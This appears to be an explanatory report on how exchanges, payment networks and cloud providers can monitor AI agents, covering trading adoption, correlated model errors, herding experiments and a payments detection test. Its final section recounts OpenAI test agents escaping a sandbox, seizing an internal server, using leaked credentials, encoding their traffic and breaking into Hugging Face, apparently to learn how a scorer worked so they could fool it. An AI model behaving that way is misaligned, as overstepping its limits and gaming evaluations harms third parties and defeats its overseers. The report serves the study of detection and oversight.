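# Surveillance of AI agents by exchanges, payment networks and cloud providers

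## Agents, their owners and the venues they share

In venue-level surveillance, the company that operates a piece of shared infrastructure monitors everyone who uses it. Stock exchanges have done this for decades, checking all their members' orders for signs of manipulation. Payment networks similarly look for fraud, and cloud providers look for abuse of their machines. AI agents now place orders, pay for goods and run code on the same infrastructure as people and older software, and an agent's owner does not always notice when the agent goes wrong. The open question is how much the infrastructure's operator can detect that the owner misses, and what the operator can do about it.

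An AI agent is an AI system that carries out a series of actions, such as placing orders, making payments or running commands, with little or no human approval of each step. Most agents today consist of a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, and tools, which are functions the model can call to read or change something outside itself. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) distinguishes tools that fetch data, tools that analyse it and "action" tools, which change something, for example by editing a file, sending an email or transferring money. An agent can do only what its tools allow. Without a payment tool, or a browser and somebody's card details, a model can recommend a purchase but can't make it.

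The agent's owner is the person or firm that runs it and answers for what it does. In a trading firm, more than one person may share this role. The Financial Markets Standards Board (FMSB), in *AI in Trading* (2026), calls for a clear owner of each agent's code and a clear "business owner" who oversees its use and risk. A private investor who sets up an agent at a broker has no such staff, and the law has not settled who pays when that investor's agent makes a mistake. Roberts (2026), in *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions*, reports that Robinhood, a large American retail broker, does not consider hosting agents to be financial advice and sees a customer who follows one as being in much the same position as a customer who asked the internet or a friend.

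A venue is shared infrastructure on which the agents of many owners act. The term comes from finance, where it means a place to trade, but it also fits payment networks, clouds and model APIs. A broker that lets thousands of customers connect agents is also a venue.

Each kind of venue keeps a different record of the same agent. An exchange records the price, size and time of each order, but not the reason for it. A payment network records who paid whom, how much and when. A cloud provider has data on computing use and network traffic, so it can tell how hard a customer's machines are working and which addresses they exchange data with. A model API provider, a company that gives customers access to its AI models over the internet, has the prompts and outputs. These come closest to showing what the agent was trying to do, though the provider may never learn whether an order its model drafted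 reached a market.

Lynn Martin, president of the New York Stock Exchange, said in an interview at a Fortune conference that the exchange received 1.2 trillion order messages on a peak day in April 2025, compared with about 350 billion on a volatile day four years earlier (Roytburg, *AI trading is flooding Wall Street*, 2025). The exchange uses AI to search these messages for misconduct because, according to Martin, people could not keep up. The count covers every kind of trader, so it shows how much activity the exchange must monitor but is only weak evidence of how widely AI agents are used.

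### How agents differ from older trading algorithms

Software was trading without human approval of each order long before language models existed. AI agents differ from that earlier software in how much they decide. *AI Agents in Financial Markets* (Gong, 2026) divides financial automation into three generations. The first follows explicit rules. A program told to sell 100,000 shares by the close, for example, only splits the order into small pieces and times them. The second uses machine learning to forecast prices or defaults, and a person decides what to do with the forecast. The third, AI agents, handles every step from information to action. Given an objective in plain English, an agent can read the news, form a view, choose a trade and send the order through a broker's tool.

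Supervising an agent differs from supervising a rule-based program, whose owner can list in advance what it may do and test it against that list. An agent's owner can restrict its tools and money but cannot list the strategies it may come up with. Stein draws a similar contrast, writing that agents can devise new strategies and adapt them more readily than narrow trade-execution software can.

The boundary is not sharp. Gong's generations overlap, and a single firm may combine all of them in one workflow. FMSB declines to draw a fixed line between AI and other techniques because, it argues, technical change would quickly make it outdated. A program that learns to quote bond prices by trial and reward has no language model or fixed rulebook, but it still counts as an agent under the definition above if nobody approves its quotes individually.

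### How widely agents act on venues

Retail brokers opened their systems to agents during 2026. Robinhood did so on 27 May through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for linking AI models to outside data and services. The launch included a virtual credit card that agents can use to make purchases, according to SiliconANGLE's *Robinhood opens its platform to AI agents for trading* (2026). An agent trades from its own account, which holds only money the customer has moved there, and does not need approval for each transaction. The Information reported more than 70,000 of these accounts by early July, compared with Robinhood's 27.7 million customers. Robinhood (2026) announced that over 150,000 customers had opened one by 29 September.

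That same week the company began offering all of its roughly 29 million customers a ready-made agent inside the app, so they no longer needed the technical skill to connect one. The customer picks a model from OpenAI or Anthropic and gives it instructions, which can range from an order for $200 of Ford stock to an open-ended strategy that runs overnight. Customers can cap how much the agent trades at a time. They can also require it to ask before each transaction, though Roberts describes this as optional.

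Other firms have also begun to connect AI systems to their trading platforms. In June the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase launched a service that lets assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude trade and pay from a user's account within limits the user sets, and the German broker Scalable Capital has since opened its platform to the major assistants, The News International reported in *Your AI agent can now trade your money* (2026). The article also reports a warning from FINRA, the self-regulatory body of American brokers, that trading agents can act beyond their authority. In October Interactive Brokers began to accept orders from connected AI systems without approval of each trade, according to Bulusu (2026) in *Interactive Brokers rolls outs natural language AI trading interface*. Charles Schwab has been more cautious, and the pilot it outlined that month connects a single AI model and bars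 it from moving client funds, EconoTimes reported in *Schwab Tests Trader AI Access While Barring Model From Moving Money* (2026).

The sums are still small. Robinhood's agentic accounts held more than $250 million in late October, while the whole platform held nearly $400 billion, according to the earnings call published by the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *Robinhood(HOOD.US)Q3电话会* (2026). The agentic share was therefore about 0.06%. Roberts reports that agents were "transacting" on Robinhood nearly 30 million times a day in late September. That averages almost 200 times a day for each agentic account then open, which is implausibly many for trades alone, so the count probably includes requests for prices and other data.

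Professional trading firms move far more money than retail customers but have handed over less of the decision to AI. In February 2026 FMSB described AI in wholesale markets as mostly small modules inside larger systems, for example one that forecasts trading volume or recommends where to send an order. Limits on price and order size sit outside the AI and can block what it proposes, and human traders can intervene. FMSB said fully autonomous trading systems were "not yet a reality". It based this account on discussions with its members, who have an interest in appearing well supervised, and published it before the retail launches. But professionals' views seem to have changed little since. In late November St. Clair (2026), in *Agentic traders 'a long way off,' say their human counterparts*, found traders citing the risk of rogue agents as one reason they expect to keep their jobs for a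 while. Autonomy has therefore come first to customers with modest balances, who individually can do little damage but are the least equipped to monitor an agent.

Outside finance, the best evidence is about the tools agents use. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, collected 177,436 tools from public MCP servers (small programs that each offer an agent one or more tools) and tracked their downloads from November 2024 to February 2026. Over that period, action tools rose from 27% to 65% of downloads. Software development accounts for 67% of the tools and 90% of server downloads. Finance is an outlier among high-stakes occupations, with more action tools than the general pattern would predict. The number of servers able to make payments rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026.

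Downloads count installations, however, and Stein could not observe whether agents then used the tools. The figures may reflect what developers were trying out more than what businesses rely on. They also leave out private tools, so they could overstate or understate use. They do show fairly well that developers are equipping agents to change things, whereas a year and a half earlier they mostly equipped them to look things up.

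### Why an owner may miss what its agent does

In most respects an agent's owner is best placed to supervise it, because the owner wrote the instructions, knows what the agent is for, and can log every step. But the owner can still miss misbehaviour, for reasons that need different remedies.

The owner's monitoring can fail. Suppose a building firm's agent pays suppliers and logs each payment. A bank is slow to respond, so the agent tries again, and a software fault keeps the repeat payments out of the log. The firm's bookkeeper finds one payment of $4,000, but the payment network has a record of eleven, all to the same account within an hour. A better log would also have revealed the error, but the venue provides a useful second check because its records don't depend on the software that broke.

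An agent's log can be complete and still show its owner nothing wrong, because some patterns appear only across the agents of several owners. Suppose 3,000 people have each told an agent to protect their savings, and most of these agents run on the same two or three models. Within a minute of a false report about a small company, 2,000 of the agents each sell a few hundred dollars' worth of its shares, and the price collapses. Each owner's log shows a single prudent sale, but the exchange can see the pattern because it has all the orders.

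FMSB gives a similar hypothetical example involving professional dealers. Two dealers independently deploy self-learning agents to quote prices in the same corporate bonds. If the agents arrive at similar strategies, they may pull back at the same moment and jolt the market, even though the dealers never coordinated. FMSB argues that automated trading has always carried this risk and that firms' existing procedures for validating and testing models address it. But those procedures examine one firm's model at a time. They can make a dealer's agent less prone to overreact, but they don't give the dealer access to the other dealer's orders. A venue has both dealers' orders, which neither dealer could obtain by being more careful.

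An agent's owner could often find the harm it does to outsiders but has little reason to look. For example, a travel company might rent a cloud server and have an agent collect hotel prices. To finish sooner, the agent sends thousands of requests a second to a small hotel chain's website, and the site stops working for everyone else. The travel company gets its price list early and has no complaint, but the cloud provider's records contain a flood of traffic to one address.

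FMSB raises the possibility that a trading agent trained to get good prices discovers that placing large orders and quickly cancelling them helps its other orders fill. This is spoofing, a form of market manipulation, and in the owner's accounts it would look like good performance. Making owners pay for such harm would give them a reason to look for it. That is a task for the law more than for surveillance, but somebody has to detect the harm before the owner can be made to pay.

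### From identifying an agent to sharing the finding

A venue's work has five steps: identify, record, detect, stop and share. The cloud provider in the hotel example would need all five. It must identify the agent by tying the traffic to one customer and, if that customer runs several agents, to one of them. It must record enough of the activity, and keep the records long enough, to reconstruct what happened. It must detect the problem by distinguishing this traffic from that of a busy but harmless customer, usually with an alert, an automatic signal that some activity matches a suspicious pattern and deserves review. It must be able to stop the agent by slowing its connection or suspending the account, preferably without also shutting down the travel company's booking system. And it must share what it found with the owner, and perhaps with other providers, because a customer shut out of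 one cloud can rent a server from another.

A venue can be good at one of these steps and poor at another. Robinhood can easily identify the agents that trade from its separate accounts, since only agents use them. Stein points out that an agent operating an ordinary web browser is much harder to tell from a person. Agents are moving in that direction, as general-purpose tools, such as those for controlling a browser or a whole computer, grew from 41% to 50% of downloads during the study period. A website that cannot tell agents from people can still block an account that misbehaves, but it cannot know whether the next account, which has done nothing wrong so far, belongs to another copy of the same agent.

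## What pooled activity shows that one owner's records cannot

The harm agents do together, as when 2,000 savers' agents all sell the same share, depends on how closely their decisions are related. If the agents err independently, some buy when they should sell and others do the reverse, so their errors largely cancel, whereas errors they all share add up. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for this effect and tests it on language models that trade in a simulated market.

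### How similar mistakes add up

Ross and colleagues split each agent's action into two parts. The corrective part responds to the gap between a share's price and its true value, and pushes the price towards that value. If a share is worth $120 and trades at $100, the corrective part is the buying that the $20 gap prompts. The non-corrective part is everything else in the order, such as a reaction to a recent trend, a news story or a shortage of cash. For N agents, the variance of the average non-corrective part is

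Var(r̄) = (1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Here r̄ is the average of the N agents' non-corrective parts at one moment. The symbol σ² is the variance of a single agent's non-corrective part, which measures how much it changes from one situation to another. The symbol ρ is the average correlation between the non-corrective parts of two agents, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together.

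The formula follows from the definition of variance. The variance of an average of N quantities is the sum of all their variances and covariances, divided by N². There are N variances of σ² each and N(N − 1) covariances of ρσ² each, which gives σ²/N + (N − 1)ρσ²/N. This rearranges into the expression above. Its first term shrinks towards zero as more agents join. Its second term, which Ross and colleagues call the floor, does not contain N, so it stays the same however many agents there are.

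For the models they tested, they estimate a single-model variance of 0.021 and a floor of 0.010, which implies a ρ of about 0.48.

| Number of agents | Variance of the average, ρ ≈ 0.48 | Variance of the average, independent agents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.021 | 0.021 |
| 10 | 0.0111 | 0.0021 |
| 1,000 | 0.01001 | 0.000021 |

Going from one agent to ten roughly halves the variance of the average order, but going from ten to 1,000 cuts the remaining variance by only about a tenth. At 1,000 agents, the variance is about 480 times what it would be if the agents were independent, so the average order typically swings about 22 times as widely (the square root of 480). It varies about as much as the average order of two independent agents.

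An owner's records give only the first row. The owner can measure σ² as precisely as it likes by running its agent through many situations, but it will get 0.021 whether ρ is 0 or 1, because ρ is the correlation between agents and the owner has records of only one.

A careful owner could estimate ρ without a venue's data by using the method of Ross and colleagues, who gave several models the same situations and compared the answers. But laboratory tests cannot show how many agents are trading on each model, what they have read that morning or how much money they control, and the size of the combined swing depends on all of these.

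The last row of the table also extrapolates a long way, since the researchers checked the formula only against groups of two to eight models. They averaged five answers from each model before comparing, which removes some of the randomness. An individual agent therefore probably varies more than 0.021 suggests. The floor should be less affected, because randomness that is independent between agents adds nothing to their covariance.

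### Three experiments with trading agents

The estimates come from the first of three experiments. Seven models each responded to 64 trading scenarios, which differed in the gap between price and value, the recent trend, the volatility and the views of analysts. An appendix lists eight models rather than seven, ranging from Meta's small Llama 3.2 3B to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers removed the part of each answer that the price gap explained, then correlated what was left for all 21 pairs of models.

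Pairs of more capable models, as ranked by two general benchmarks unrelated to trading, were more alike. Capability and a shared provider together accounted for 48% or 58% of the variation between pairs, depending on the benchmark. Coming from the same company made no significant difference on its own. The trend with capability is less certain than these figures suggest, because each model appears in six of the 21 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. Not all non-corrective behaviour is a mistake either, since it includes sensible reactions to an analyst's view.

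In their second experiment, Ross and colleagues built a market in a single share. Its true value was 100 for the first third of the 100 rounds, 120 for the second and 90 for the last. Some traders were AI agents, each with a noisy estimate of the true value, and the rest bought and sold at random. A market maker adjusted its prices to the balance of buy and sell orders. The researchers raised the proportion of AI traders from none to all, using one model at a time and five runs per setting.

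Prices followed the true value more closely each time the share of AI traders increased. When all the traders were AI agents, the average gap between price and value was about 1.3 points with Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite, 1.7 with Claude Haiku 4.5 and 2.1 with Claude Sonnet 4.6. The gap was smallest with Gemini because it traded most aggressively on any mispricing it found. Agents that act alike can therefore make a market work better if their information is roughly right.

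In the third experiment, every agent read eight pieces of market commentary each round. In the control runs, these were generic remarks that pointed in different directions. In the other runs, all eight falsely claimed that the displayed value was 25–30% too high and told the agents to trade on a lower figure. With the false commentary, prices were further from value when there were more AI traders. In a market made up entirely of AI agents, the average gap between price and value was five to seven times as large as in a market of random traders.

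The agents' orders show why. Every order pushed the price towards the true value when the commentary was mixed, but when it was false, only 68% of Gemini's orders, 54% of Haiku's and 42% of Sonnet's did. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) reports a similar result with newer models from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google. All three sold their whole position after reading one fake headline, and a simulated market with 400 agents that behaved this way crashed in every run.

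The third experiment is close to a worst case. All the AI traders in a run used the same model and read the same text, with no well-informed trader to buy when the price fell too far. The commentary also contained an instruction, so the experiment partly measures whether agents obey instructions. Ross and colleagues note that real markets have many related assets, liquidity that changes with conditions and traders who adapt, any of which could strengthen or weaken the effect. The strongest model they used was Claude Sonnet 4.6, so it remains to be tested whether stronger models are more alike.

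The agents tend to move together in both the second and third experiments. The researchers know which episode is harmful because they set the true value themselves, but an exchange has no such value to check against. If 2,000 agents sell a share at once, the exchange's order records can establish that they did. Someone would still have to check the news to find out whether the agents were all responding correctly to real bad news.

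### Copying others and thinking alike

A study by two Federal Reserve economists seems to point the other way. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, found that AI agents followed the crowd less than human professionals did. They repeated an experiment first run with 32 people who worked for financial institutions in London, replacing the people with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro.

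In the experiment, an asset is worth either 0 or 100 with equal probability. Each trader receives a private hint, white for good news or blue for bad, which is right 70% of the time. The traders act one after another, and everyone can see the earlier trades and the current price. Before each trade, they state what they would do on a white hint and on a blue one. A trader who would buy in both cases is ignoring the hint, and is herding if most earlier trades were purchases.

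In the simpler version of the game, the AI agents followed their hints fully in 61% of decisions, compared with 46% for the professionals. The agents made the same trade whatever the hint in 9% of decisions, compared with 19% for the professionals. Each time the agents did this, they traded against the crowd. In the second version, the market maker does not know whether there is any news, so prices adjust slowly and following the crowd sometimes pays. The agents followed their hints in 97% of these decisions, compared with 51% for the professionals. They never herded, although herding would have been the better choice more than a third of the time.

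Instructions can weaken this reluctance. In the second version, Hansen and Lee told the agents when herding would be profitable, and the agents herded in 47% of decisions. Owners who tune their agents for profit could easily have the same effect.

Other evidence casts doubt on whether AI agents copy less than people. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) compares an experiment on agents that could see one another's recommendations with an older study of people who could see how often others had downloaded each song. The agents departed from their independent judgement about nine times as far as the people did when the social cue was weak, and about four times as far when it was strong. The two groups did different tasks, so the ratios are only a rough guide. Models built to reason before answering were swayed less easily than other models, but more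 easily than the people.

Hansen and Lee disagree with Ross and colleagues mostly because the two studies measure different things. Hansen and Lee count a trader as herding only if it sets aside its own information to follow others, and they explicitly exclude the effect of many firms using the same models. Ross and colleagues measure whether agents act alike for any reason, which includes agents that act alike because they share a model, even if neither copies the other.

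Hansen and Lee's results include two cases of agents acting alike that do not count as herding under the narrow definition. In one round, all the agents running Claude 3.5 declined to trade at a price of 30 after a blue hint. One of them explained that a blue hint alone makes the asset worth 30, so there was nothing to gain. It had ignored what the earlier trades revealed. In a variant where red meant good news and green meant bad, Claude 3.5 got every decision backwards. On a real exchange, this second error would have produced many orders that were all wrong in the same way.

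The studies also differed in the information agents received. Hansen and Lee drew each agent's hint separately, so agents that trusted their own information brought different views to the market. In the third experiment of Ross and colleagues, everyone had the same false information, and trusting it caused the damage. Both results could be right, because ρ in the formula is lower with separate hints than with shared commentary.

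An experiment could test this explanation by independently varying how much the agents' information overlaps and whether they can see each other's trades. If the explanation is correct, agents should behave more alike as their information overlaps more, even when they can't see each other's trades. If they converge only when they can see those trades, copying is the main problem.

Central banks are building a simulated market for tests of this kind. In June 2026 the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), a bank for central banks, launched the project with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. In BIS's *Project Logos* (2026), language-model agents manage portfolios alongside managers that follow fixed rules. The central banks want to observe how the agents interpret information, allocate money and respond to constraints, and which conditions make their decisions more or less alike.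 BIS also plans to run tests under stress, test possible interventions, and produce a proof of concept and a report. Researchers can vary one condition at a time in the simulation, which nobody can do in a live market, but they can't use it to measure how alike the agents now trading are.

### What is known about live trading

*AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on trading agents, concluded that no single firm's records can show whether agents herd, collude or fail together. There is very little evidence on whether they do. Economists have long had measures for this, including one that tests whether more traders in a group buy or sell the same share than chance would produce. None of the studies in the survey had applied such a measure to live trading by agents.

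The closest available record comes from *Unanimously Bullish* (Zhang, 2026), which collected daily recommendations from Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek on 24 large American-listed stocks, most of them in technology, from February to November 2026. When all three models rated the same stock on the same day, they all recommended buying it at least 95% of the time, both in calm markets and after falls. The correlation between their errors was 0.96, which makes the three models equivalent to 1.03 independent ones by the same arithmetic as above. Their majority recommendation was right 59.9% of the time, compared with an expected 64.9% for three independent models of the same accuracy.

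The figure of 0.96 probably overstates how alike the models are in general. Zhang measured the correlation only on days when all three models said buy or sell, and did not count advice to hold as a call. DeepSeek recommended selling in 27.5% of its calls overall, so much of its disagreement must have fallen on days when another model made no call. The study also covers only one market over nine months, and it measures recommendations rather than orders. Even so, the three companies' models were asked separately and gave nearly the same advice on the days when they all said buy or sell.

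Spreading customers over several models makes their agents' errors less correlated, but much of the correlation remains. This matters for a broker such as Robinhood, whose ready-made agent runs on a model from one of two companies. In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) had small open models bet on the answers to quiz questions. Ten agents running the same model were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters, and the figure barely changed between five agents and 40. The error correlation was 0.68 between copies of one model and 0.40 between models from different families. This is compatible with the finding of Ross and colleagues that a shared provider makes no difference, because they compared only different models, not copies of the same one.

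Begin and colleagues recommend that trading platforms monitor the effective number of independent agents, which they could not get from a list of the models in use. *Shared Models, Selective Trading, and Order Flow* (2026) points out that prices depend on which models' decisions become orders, and that this can change with how an event is described. One description may lead every model to trade, while another may lead to orders only from models that would sell. The same models can therefore produce varied orders one day and one-sided orders the next. An exchange can see this difference in the combined orders, which individual owners do not have.

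### What a payment system adds to its banks

No one has yet tested how much better an exchange could monitor agents than their owners can. *Project Hertha*, a joint project of the BIS and the Bank of England published in 2025, ran a comparable test for payments. It compared how well banks and a payment system could detect money laundering, separately and together, in data that contained no AI agents.

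BIS could not use real payments, because no data set covers many banks and labels the criminal accounts. It trained AI models on anonymised bank records and used the models to generate a year of payments in an artificial country that resembled the United Kingdom, with 1.8 million accounts at eight banks and 308 million transactions. It then inserted 2,000 laundering schemes of ten types, based on published reports and expert advice. In a "fan-in" scheme, for example, many accounts pay into one, and in a "simple cycle" the money returns to where it started. About 1% of accounts and 0.04% of transactions were criminal.

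Each party had only the data it would have in practice. A bank had everything about its own customers, including their cash withdrawals and payments by other methods, but nothing about accounts elsewhere. The payment system had every transfer it carried between the banks, but only the time, amount, purpose and a coded identifier for each side. If stolen money passes through accounts at five banks in an afternoon, each bank's records show a customer receiving a sum and sending it on. The payment system's records show the whole chain, but not that one of the accounts belongs to a student who has just started depositing large amounts of cash.

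BIS trained the same kind of detection model for each party on nine months of data covering seven of the ten types of scheme, then tested it on the remaining three months. It left the other three types out of training to see how well the models detected unfamiliar schemes. Each model flagged the 1% of accounts it rated most suspicious. The payment system's model alone found 39% of the criminal accounts, and the banks' models alone found 44%. When the banks' models also used the payment system's risk scores, they found 49%.

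Criminal accounts made up 1% of the total, and each model flagged 1% of accounts. Assuming the share of criminal accounts was the same in the test as in the training data, every 100,000 accounts would include 1,000 criminal ones, and each model would flag 1,000.

| Who monitors the accounts | Criminal accounts flagged | Harmless accounts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Payment system alone | 390 | 610 |
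| Banks alone | 440 | 560 |
| Banks using the payment system's scores | 490 | 510 |

The banks correctly flagged 50 more accounts and wrongly flagged 50 fewer, but they still missed 510 criminal accounts. BIS reports a 12% gain over what the banks found alone, which amounts to five percentage points. The gain was larger for the unfamiliar schemes. Out of every 1,000 accounts in those schemes, the payment system alone found 310, the banks alone 330, and the two together 410, which BIS reports as a 26% improvement.

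In every arrangement, more than half of the flags fell on innocent customers, and the proportion would usually be higher where crime is rarer than 1%. The payment system could be much more accurate if it flagged fewer accounts. Only 5% of its 500 most suspicious accounts were innocent, but when BIS flagged enough accounts to catch 51% of the criminal ones, 73% of the flags were false.

Analysis of payment system data helped most with schemes that spread over many accounts at different banks, and doubled detection accuracy for some of them. It helped much less with schemes that used few accounts or mixed transfers with cash, because most of the evidence lay outside the payment system. Banks that relied on the payment system's scores alone did worse than banks that ignored them. Results were best when the banks' models used the score as one input among others and learned from past cases when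 to rely on it. BIS calls the improvement "material, but small" and the method a supplementary tool.

The test may overstate how well both sides would perform in practice. The banks in Hertha did far better than real banks appear to do. BIS cites estimates that the authorities recover less than 2% of laundered money and that up to 95% of alerts are false. Experts wrote the schemes in the test, which were probably more regular than those of real criminals. The test also had no business accounts, whose large and varied payments might have hidden some of the schemes.

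An agent's owner, like a bank, knows a lot about a few accounts, while a venue, like a payment system, knows a little about many. The owner should have a larger advantage than the banks had, because it wrote the agent's instructions and can read its logs, whereas a bank has to guess what its customers intend. But a bank has a legal duty to look for laundering, and an owner whose agent is harming someone else may have no reason to look. In Hertha, it worked for the payment system to supply a warning and the bank to investigate, but the same division of labour works for agents only when the owner is willing to investigate.

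Hertha also suggests that a venue can't make up for a lack of known cases by looking for anything unusual. The results above come from models trained on labelled examples of crime. When BIS tried models that searched for rare patterns instead, the share of criminal accounts that the payment system found fell from 39% to 6%, and more than nine in ten flags were false. Even on the unfamiliar schemes, models trained on other kinds of laundering found 31%, against 5% for those that searched for rare patterns. A venue that begins to monitor AI agents will have few confirmed cases to learn from. To collect more, it would need owners to report whether the activity it flagged was a fault, an attack or what they had asked for.

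## Incidents in which someone other than the owner raised the alarm

Project Hertha tested detection on invented crimes, and its data contained no AI agents. Published accounts of real agents that went wrong are scarce, but three from 2025 and 2026 include some detail on who noticed and how. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, stopped a group of agents that had broken into its systems, and OpenAI realised a week later that the agents were its own. Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged traffic from an agent called ROME while its developers were still training it. In the third case, a breach of an Australian government health portal, the owner was again OpenAI, which found the breach itself and told the government.

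### The intrusion into Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software, using a benchmark called ExploitGym. The models ran as agents in a sandbox, an isolated environment with no direct internet connection. They escaped and attacked Hugging Face, which they expected to hold material that would help them score well.

Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes a timeline in which Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 of the agents' actions, from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The agents worked from outside servers for two days. They entered Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users, on 11 July, at 04:38 according to OpenAI's technical report. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, after about 58 hours, most of them over a weekend. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face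 Incident in Plain English*, notes that Hugging Face later corrected its account to separate this period from the longer campaign of four and a half days.

Hugging Face detected the intrusion through its own monitoring. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, explains that a language model sorts the warnings from its security tools, and that a connection between several warnings revealed the intrusion. The company took longer to act on them. Recorded Future's *The Hugging Face Hack was Cheap Persistence at Work* says Hugging Face reported that its tools had combined the warnings into one coherent signal, but that nobody judged it serious enough to wake the response team in time. A summary of the same timeline, noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, says the warnings were connected only after the attack, but it also attributes the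 delay to a failure to escalate.

Recorded Future sells products meant to fix this problem, so it has an interest in the diagnosis. But Hugging Face's own remedies support the diagnosis, since a serious alert now pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. According to OpenAI's reconstruction, the agents went from running commands on one machine to administrator access on several groups of machines in under 13 hours, which means Hugging Face stopped them more than a day after they gained that access.

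Hugging Face managed four of the five steps in a venue's work: record, detect, stop and share. It did not manage to identify the attacker. On 16 July it could describe the attacker as an autonomous system resembling security researchers' tools, but it did not know which model the system ran on. An agent identifier probably would not have helped, because the agents used credentials that other people had leaked.

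Hugging Face recovered many of the 17,600 actions from logs on the agents' outside base, which it obtained while stopping the agents. The logs were hard to read because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search turned up only a quarter of the stolen secrets that Hugging Face found after working out the encoding. Commercial AI models refused to help with the analysis because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so Hugging Face switched to an openly available model on its own machines.

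A long list of actions did not establish what the agents were trying to do. Hugging Face inferred that they wanted to steal the test's solutions, and OpenAI gives much the same explanation. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, drew on the agents' own reasoning, which OpenAI had kept. Their organisations, the evaluation group METR and the safety group Redwood Research, told Fortune that the agents could already produce the answers. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, reports that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it. Hugging Face could not have tested this interpretation without OpenAI's records.

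### When OpenAI noticed

On 21 July OpenAI (2026) acknowledged that its models were responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face and wrote that its security team had "discovered this anomalous activity internally". That sentence directly follows a description of the break-in, so a reader could easily conclude that OpenAI had detected it. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, gives a different sequence of events.

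OpenAI learned of Hugging Face's disclosure and contacted the company on 17 July as a customer concerned about its own data. At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, one of OpenAI's monitoring tools raised an alert about unusual requests involving identities and access rights in its research systems. These requests played no part in the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI says it had no indication at the time that the two were related. OpenAI began to stop the ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours after the alert.

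On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored on an outside service, and asked Hugging Face to replace them. Hugging Face had already replaced two because it knew its attacker had taken them. In its own investigation, Hugging Face had also found the name of an OpenAI server and the same storage account. Together, these findings connected the agents to the attack. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) gives the same account, based on a talk by OpenAI at the Black Hat security conference.

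OpenAI found suspicious activity internally, but almost six days after Hugging Face had stopped the attack. Press reports fit this sequence. According to Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*, Reuters placed the first signs at OpenAI on the weekend of 18–19 July. After the technical report came out, Forlini wrote that OpenAI had been unaware of the breach until a week after it happened.

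OpenAI had noticed the agents misbehaving inside its own systems before July. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through a shared software server, and also saw cases of forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, and the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded the server, responders discovered that the agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI took the server offline, rebuilt it with some of the weaknesses fixed, and resumed its security tests on 7 July. The agents regained internet access on 8 July.

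OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. It says the leaders responsible for incident response did not know about the agents' message board or grasp its significance. The test itself may also have contributed, because staff who run an evaluation of hacking skills expect security alerts and so have a harmless explanation for them. Hugging Face had no such explanation for someone taking over its machines. Knowing an agent's purpose usually helps its owner interpret alerts, but here it may have made them easier to dismiss.

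Some of the sequence remains uncertain. OpenAI presents the alert of 19 July as independent of Hugging Face's disclosure, but staff who had read the disclosure three days earlier may have taken the alert more seriously. The review by Wijk and colleagues covers 26 June to 13 July, so it does not check what OpenAI knew on 19 and 20 July. OpenAI hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate key findings, but the dates of OpenAI's detection still come mainly from OpenAI itself. It is unclear whether Hugging Face had recognised the server's name as OpenAI's before the two companies exchanged information.

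The companies' timelines also differ in smaller ways. OpenAI says the agents got back onto the internet on 8 July, after it had rebuilt the server. That is a day before the first action that Hugging Face recovered. Hugging Face reports the agents running commands on their outside base at 04:01 on 9 July, while OpenAI gives the time as 08:30. Differences of this size are not surprising, since the two companies worked from different logs, and they hardly affect the gap of almost six days.

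OpenAI would probably have discovered the intrusion without Hugging Face's help, since it found the stolen credentials itself. But it would not have found them before 20 July, and the agents might have kept their access until then. Hugging Face's monitoring therefore brought the discovery forward by about a week.

### Whether other services noticed

OpenAI disclosed on 28 July that the agents also used accounts at four other services during the attack. They used one to relay traffic and stage files, another for storage, and only read data in the remaining two. They also used public websites for pasting text, capturing web requests and taking screenshots.

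Modal, a cloud provider, was one of the companies affected. One of its customers had left an application open to the internet, and the agents used it as their base. Modal has said that its platform and the barriers between its customers were not breached. OpenAI identified the affected outside services in its investigation and describes no warning from any of them. From 9 to 13 July, the agents used somebody else's leaked login to store files at a service that OpenAI calls only "Organization 1". The files were still publicly accessible when OpenAI's responders began removing them around 20 July, so Organization 1 had apparently not acted on the account.

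Any one service had little to notice, though it could have noticed something and not reported it. The agents used working credentials and spread their traffic over many services. noze counts more than a hundred single-use addresses at one request-capture service alone. Modal rents out computers for running code, so a customer's application that runs commands looks much like ordinary use.

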